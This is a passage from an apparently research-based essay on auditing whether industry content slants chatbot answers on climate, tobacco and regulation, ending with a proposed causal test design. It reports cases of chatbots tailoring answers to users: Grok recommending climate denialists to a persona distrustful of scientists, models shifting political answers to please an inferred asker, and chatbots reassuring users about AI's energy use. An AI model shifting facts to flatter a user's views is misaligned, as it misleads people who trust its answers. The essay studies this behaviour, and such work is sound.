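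Global Witness's test was more about the companies' responsibility than about policy, and it found the chatbots too lenient on responsibility. *AI Vital To Our Future* (hatrack, 2025), a forum post, reproduces part of a Sustainable Views article about the report. According to the article, the chatbots gave companies' accounts of their efforts to protect the climate the same weight as criticism of them. Global Witness wanted chatbots to convey the industry's "overwhelming failure" to take serious action.

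That is a campaigner's standard, and a chatbot that presented both sides evenly would fail it. But some of the disagreement about oil companies is easier to resolve than the one over vaping, because the companies publish what they spend on fossil fuels and on renewable energy. An answer that praised BP's net-zero pledge and left out those figures would be incomplete by almost any standard.

### Small steps on climate policy

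A study led by Hamish van der Ven at the University of British Columbia, published in *Environmental Research Letters*, comes closer to policy. The researchers analysed 1,512 answers from four chatbots about nine environmental problems. According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental rather than radical solutions, favoured Western scientific perspectives, and largely ignored Indigenous and local knowledge.

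The chatbots emphasised the responsibility of governments. The Daily Climate reports that they downplayed the roles of businesses and investors, whereas Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* says they assigned businesses some responsibility but overlooked investors and finance. Van der Ven was surprised by how often the chatbots recommended public awareness and education. He says the evidence overwhelmingly shows that these do not work.

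Schools, charities and governments all recommend public education, and their websites are a more obvious source for that advice than oil companies' press releases, even though it would suit an oil company much better than advice to tax its products or restrict drilling. The emphasis on governments also fits industry influence poorly, since governments can regulate the industry. The models that Ceron and colleagues studied favoured environmental protection, but a model can do that and still recommend mild measures.

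Calling the preference for small steps a bias also assumes that larger steps deserve more attention. Many people who want strong climate action would agree, but an economist who favours a gradually rising carbon price might think the chatbots' answers were about right. The study is therefore better evidence of which solutions chatbots leave out than of which policy they should recommend.

The researchers tested older and updated chatbots, and Vote Earth Now reports that the updated ones were just as biased. All of those models are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the full study on current ones.

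Earth Hero's *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?* describes a more informal comparison in which chatbots judged their own and each other's answers. According to ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI emphasised collective action and policy, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave equal attention to individual and systemic measures. The chatbots mostly judged themselves and each other leniently, so the comparison cannot show whether the earlier pattern has changed.

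In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven, the study's lead author, worries about a more direct form of influence. He imagines an AI company selling advertising that lets an oil company such as ExxonMobil or Shell sponsor a description of climate change and its solutions.

### When the user distrusts scientists

A chatbot's answers on climate can also change without any new industry text. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler describes testing chatbots. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini repeated the scientific consensus that burning fossil fuels is heating the planet and endangering people. Grok wrote that the urgency "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe" and, when asked again a few days later, that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water". On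 a third attempt, it added a caveat, which many scientists would accept, about the risks to agriculture, infrastructure and vulnerable species. An auditor who asked Grok only once could have reported any of these responses as its usual answer.

Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) tested more systematically how chatbots' answers vary with the user. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI one of two user descriptions. One user liked scientists, supported COVID-19 lockdowns and trusted mainstream institutions. The other disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and preferred online influencers. Neither description mentioned climate change. The researchers then asked the same seven questions in the same order, using fresh accounts and clean browsers.

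Meta AI gave both users much the same information. ChatGPT suggested some known climate deniers to the distrustful user, but warned that scientists dispute many of their claims. Grok gave the conventional user reasonable information and recommended climate scientists and journalists. For the distrustful user, it recommended "climate truth-tellers", including people whom DeSmog's climate disinformation researchers list as spreading errors about climate science.

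The two users received answers from the same version of Grok, so training data alone cannot explain the difference. The description of the user must have affected which of the available claims Grok used, which is close to the sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues studied. Grok presumably drew on denialist text in its training data or search results, but the test does not show who wrote or paid for that text. The test also produced only 42 main answers, with one conversation for each combination of chatbot and user.

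Grok's answers about COP30, the 2025 climate conference, show most clearly that a model can criticise the fossil fuel industry while opposing policies meant to reduce the use of its products. Grok criticised the role of fossil fuel lobbyists at the conference, a criticism Global Witness considered legitimate. But it also blamed net-zero policies for inflation, job losses and hunger, and cited a UN food projection that the researchers could not find. An audit that counted only criticism of oil companies would have scored these answers as hostile to the industry.

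Grok also suggested that the user post in favour of more funding for carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air or from factory emissions. Global Witness notes that climate disinformation campaigns promote such solutions to reduce pressure for other action. But many independent scientists expect the world to need some carbon capture, so a recommendation to fund it is weak evidence of industry influence unless the chatbot presents it as a substitute for burning less fuel.

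In one of the seven questions, the user asked whether to stop using the chatbot because of the energy and water it consumes. All three chatbots acknowledged AI's environmental impact, but ChatGPT suggested that continued use could be "a net positive" and Grok replied "Absolutely yes -- carry on!" Only Meta AI suggested that the user might consider using it less. The reassurance served the commercial interests of OpenAI and xAI, although it could also be reasonable advice, since one person's conversations account for very little of the total energy and water use.

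## Whether marketing content caused the answers

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a tobacco sales ban is unworkable and will feed the black market. A cigarette company's web page could have caused that answer. So could the wording of the question, the pages that one search happened to return, the developer's post-training, or what the model inferred about the user. The person scoring the answer might also have called a fair statement slanted, or the evidence might support the claim. Most audits of chatbot answers about gambling, tobacco and fossil fuels only recorded the answers, so they cannot separate these explanations.

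### The wording of the question

Some answers give users what they requested, such as casinos outside a self-exclusion scheme. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that a health audit used prompts written to "strain" chatbots towards misinformation. That is a reasonable stress test, but the "half" in the title does not estimate how often ordinary questions get bad answers.

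Smaller changes, such as rewording a question, can also alter a model's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%. Loaded premises shifted answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for terms alone.

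In separate questions, an auditor could describe the same law as a "smoke-free generation policy", as a "prohibition on adults buying tobacco", and in plain words. If the black-market claim appears only with the hostile wording, that wording probably prompted it.

### The luck of one search

*What do AI assistants tell users about tobacco harm*, the pilot that found inaccuracies in 28 of 40 answers, speculates that some of the differences between chatbots came from which pages their searches happened to find. This is plausible, because the sources can change when the same question is repeated. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 consumer questions to four AI search engines up to ten times each within about a day. They measured what share of all the sources cited in two answers appeared in both, so two answers that each cite five sources and share two have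 an overlap of 2/8, or 25%. The average overlap ranged from 32% to 43% across four subject areas. Answers from consecutive days overlapped about as much, so most of the variation did not come from changes on the web.

Stability figures do not transfer well between audits. Gemini had the highest overlap of four engines in that study, about 50%, but the lowest of three in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), about 30%.

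Repeating a question makes it more likely that a source the chatbot retrieves only sometimes will appear. If a chatbot retrieves a company's page in 30% of its searches, a single run will miss the page 70% of the time, but eight runs will all miss it only 6% of the time. *Ask Again* (2026) notes that earlier studies recommended seven or eight runs for checking whether a source appears. The runs should also be spread over several weeks, because citations change over time. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that after ten weeks, 29% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website persisted for Gemini, 14% for ChatGPT and none for Perplexity.

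*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports that repeated ChatGPT searches often return different pages from the same sites, so auditors should record who owns each site as well as the page address. If answers are slanted only when the chatbot retrieves a trade body's site, the site may well have influenced them, but a single run could give a badly wrong estimate of how often this happens.

### Caution from post-training

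The tobacco pilot mostly found answers that overstated the risks of vaping and similar products. A developer could produce this pattern by training a model to follow official health advice, but health agencies' pages in the pretraining data could produce it too. Comparing a model before and after post-training, as Ceron and colleagues did with Olmo 3, helps separate these two causes.

Post-training can also hide a slant. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers shifted a model's internal activity in a direction associated with progressive advocacy. The pretrained version then wrote advocacy, while the post-trained version still wrote balanced text. A chatbot that answers neutrally may therefore still have a slant from pretraining.

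A cautious model might also resemble a pro-industry one. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the official information on 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Grok voted no on 45 and Mistral's model on 40. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests an aversion to change. A model averse to change would probably oppose a new tobacco ban, as the industry does. But it should also oppose repealing an existing ban, which the industry would support, so auditors should ask about both.

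Auditors need a similar check for deference to officials. In Barmettler's study, some models' answers usually matched the Swiss government's positions, but they matched a centrist party's positions just as often, so the answers may have been centrist rather than deferential. Auditors could compare a model's answers to questions on which regulators broadly agree with the industry, such as whether glyphosate causes cancer, with its answers to questions on which they disagree. A deferential model's answers would match the regulators' positions in both cases.

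### The model's guess about who is asking

Models often adapt their answers to the user, who in an audit is the auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether this affects the common finding that models lean left. In April 2026 they put 1,643 questions from two political quizzes and a series of Pew surveys to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then repeated 587 of the questions under six conditions that differed only in what the asker said about themselves. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total. In one condition, the prompt began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

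The researchers compared the models' answers to the survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted.

| What the asker said | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models, 500 questions) | Model said the asker wanted the Democratic answer (average, 30 questions) |
|---|---|---|
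| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the conservative introduction moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one. They argue that the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who expects a left-leaning answer. When asked to describe this person, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time.

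This is strong evidence that models adapt to a declared partisan, though some models may have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The evidence that sycophancy explains the original lean is weaker. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the unidentified asker at 3.9, near the middle. Introducing the asker as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American barely changed the answers. An auditor who asks a plain question may therefore get much the same answer as an ordinary user who reveals no politics, but that answer won't predict what a committed opponent of regulation would get.

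The effect also depends on the developer and the subject. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk. On abortion, OpenAI's system adapted to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. On climate change, five of the six systems gave every user the same position, and Grok adapted most to sceptics. Contested regulatory questions probably leave more room for adaptation than climate science does.

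An audit of tobacco answers should vary the user's stated opinion ("I think this ban is absurd") separately from their identity ("I run a vape shop"). Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* and found that a model's sensitivity to opinion did not predict its sensitivity to identity. The user's apparent views can also affect the search. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports that posing as a believer in a claim instead of a fact-checker had a small but significant effect on the credibility of the sources.

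### The grader and the evidence

Several of the audits came from groups with a stake in the result, including a Bitcoin think tank and a certifier of licensed gambling affiliates. Even an honest grader can score differently from most others. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI models judged the safety of 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while random variation between repeated judgments accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding graders with different views should therefore help more than having the same grader score everything again, though the exact figures may not apply to human graders or policy questions.

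Sometimes the evidence supports an industry's claim. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), a Cochrane review funded by Cancer Research UK, found high-certainty evidence that nicotine vapes help more people quit smoking than nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. It estimates that about 9 in 100 people quit with vapes, compared with 6 in 100 with nicotine replacement. A chatbot that reports this finding is correct, even though it agrees with vape companies.

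The same review found no sign of serious harm from nicotine vapes but called for longer and larger trials. An auditor could use the review to test whether a model's answers reflect evidence or marketing by asking the model whether vapes help people quit smoking and whether research has shown them to be safe over decades. Answers based on the evidence would be yes to the first question and no to the second. Answers that repeat sales messages might be yes to both, and overly cautious answers might be no to both.

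### What 28 out of 40 can show

Even a fair grader can measure only the answers collected. The pilot's figure of 28 out of 40 is 70%, but another 40 answers would probably give a different percentage. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty, where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of answers and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

> [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

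With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 40, the result is 0.68 ± 0.14, or about 55% to 82%.

This formula assumes 40 independent answers, but the pilot's answers came from only ten questions put to four chatbots. If one chatbot gets a question about heated tobacco wrong, the others probably will too. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per question and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* were 0.5, the 40 answers would carry as much information as 16 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 46% to 87%. Similarities between one chatbot's answers to different questions could widen it further. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error in one reading test.

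Detecting a change takes far more answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers use an industry framing, and researchers want to know whether removing industry pages lowers that to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, they need this many answers with the pages and the same number without:

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 166

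A slightly more exact formula gives about 170 answers in each condition, all of which must be independent. If the researchers ran each question ten times and *r* were again 0.5, they would need about 935 answers to 94 questions in each condition. Adding questions is therefore more efficient than repeating the same ones. Using the same questions in both conditions and comparing the answers in pairs would usually reduce the total.

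### A test of cause

To find out whether retrieved industry pages affect the answers, researchers could put the same regulatory questions to a model under four conditions:

- with web search off
- with web search on
- with web search on and industry domains blocked
- with web search on and a similar number of equally prominent independent domains blocked

The last condition is needed because removing any useful pages could change an answer. The researchers would paraphrase every question, vary what the user says about themselves, and repeat the runs over several weeks. Existing developer tools allow most of this. Anthropic's search tool accepts a list of blocked domains, and OpenAI offers one interface that always searches and another that lets the model decide whether to. Results from these tools may differ from results from the consumer apps.

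Blocking domains will miss some industry text, such as reprinted press releases, industry-funded papers in public databases and the undisclosed Reddit activity that STOP suspects. If blocking has no effect, industry text may still have reached the model by another route.

When a search engine can't return a blocked page, it may return another one instead. To isolate the effect of a single page, researchers can save the retrieved pages and generate answers with and without that page. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) defines the effect as an average difference:

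> Effect of page *d* = average score with *d* − average score without *d*

Researchers can compare the model's answers with and without a page, keeping the question, the other pages and the grader the same. The score should measure something like whether the answer states the black-market claim as fact, not whether it cites the page, because removing a page also removes citations to it. If 60 of 100 answers make the claim with the page and 45 of 100 make it without, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. Removing one copy of a press release may have no effect if another copy remains, so researchers should also test removing every copy.

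Graders from opposing sides, such as a tobacco-control researcher and a supporter of harm reduction, would score the answers without knowing the model or the condition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing two batches produced under identical conditions, which should show no real difference, and adding some deliberately slanted answers to check that the graders notice them. It also suggests deciding in advance how small an effect must be to count as none. Ruling out an effect larger than five points would take about 1,700 independent answers in each condition, ten times as many as detecting a 15-point fall.

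Researchers could test the effect of training by adapting the Chinese state-media experiment to industry text. They would train one copy of an open-weight model further on industry text and another on independent text about the same policies, then compare the copies' answers. In *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*, Lomngam, Hiscock and colleagues (2025) coded the framing in 21 submissions that tobacco companies and organisations linked to them made on the UK's ban on single-use vapes. The coded submissions could serve as labelled examples of industry text.

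The results would support different explanations:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Slanted question | The slant disappears when the wording is neutral |
| Luck of one search | The slant comes and goes between identical runs, depending on the pages retrieved |
| Post-training | The slant is present with search off and appears only after post-training |
| Adaptation to the user | The slant changes with what the user says about themselves |
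| Grader's views | Graders from opposing sides score the same answers differently |
| Good evidence | The model agrees with the industry only where independent reviews do |
| Industry pages in retrieval | Blocking industry domains reduces the slant more than blocking independent ones |
| Industry text in training | The slant is present with search off, and further training on industry text increases it more than independent text does |

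More than one explanation could be true. For example, a retrieved industry page might matter only when the user sounds hostile to regulation, so the researchers would need to test these factors together. The training experiment would show that industry text can slant a model's answers, but not that it slanted those of ChatGPT or Claude, whose training data is secret.

Nobody seems to have published a test that blocks an industry's domains and then measures a chatbot's answers about how to regulate that industry. Researchers have done parts of this on regulatory topics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked about US gun control, and the referendums Barmettler studied included a climate protection law. Timoneda found that Grok adapted its answers on gun control to users who had revealed their views only on abortion. The audit of election betting in Texas repeated each conversation and varied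 the question.
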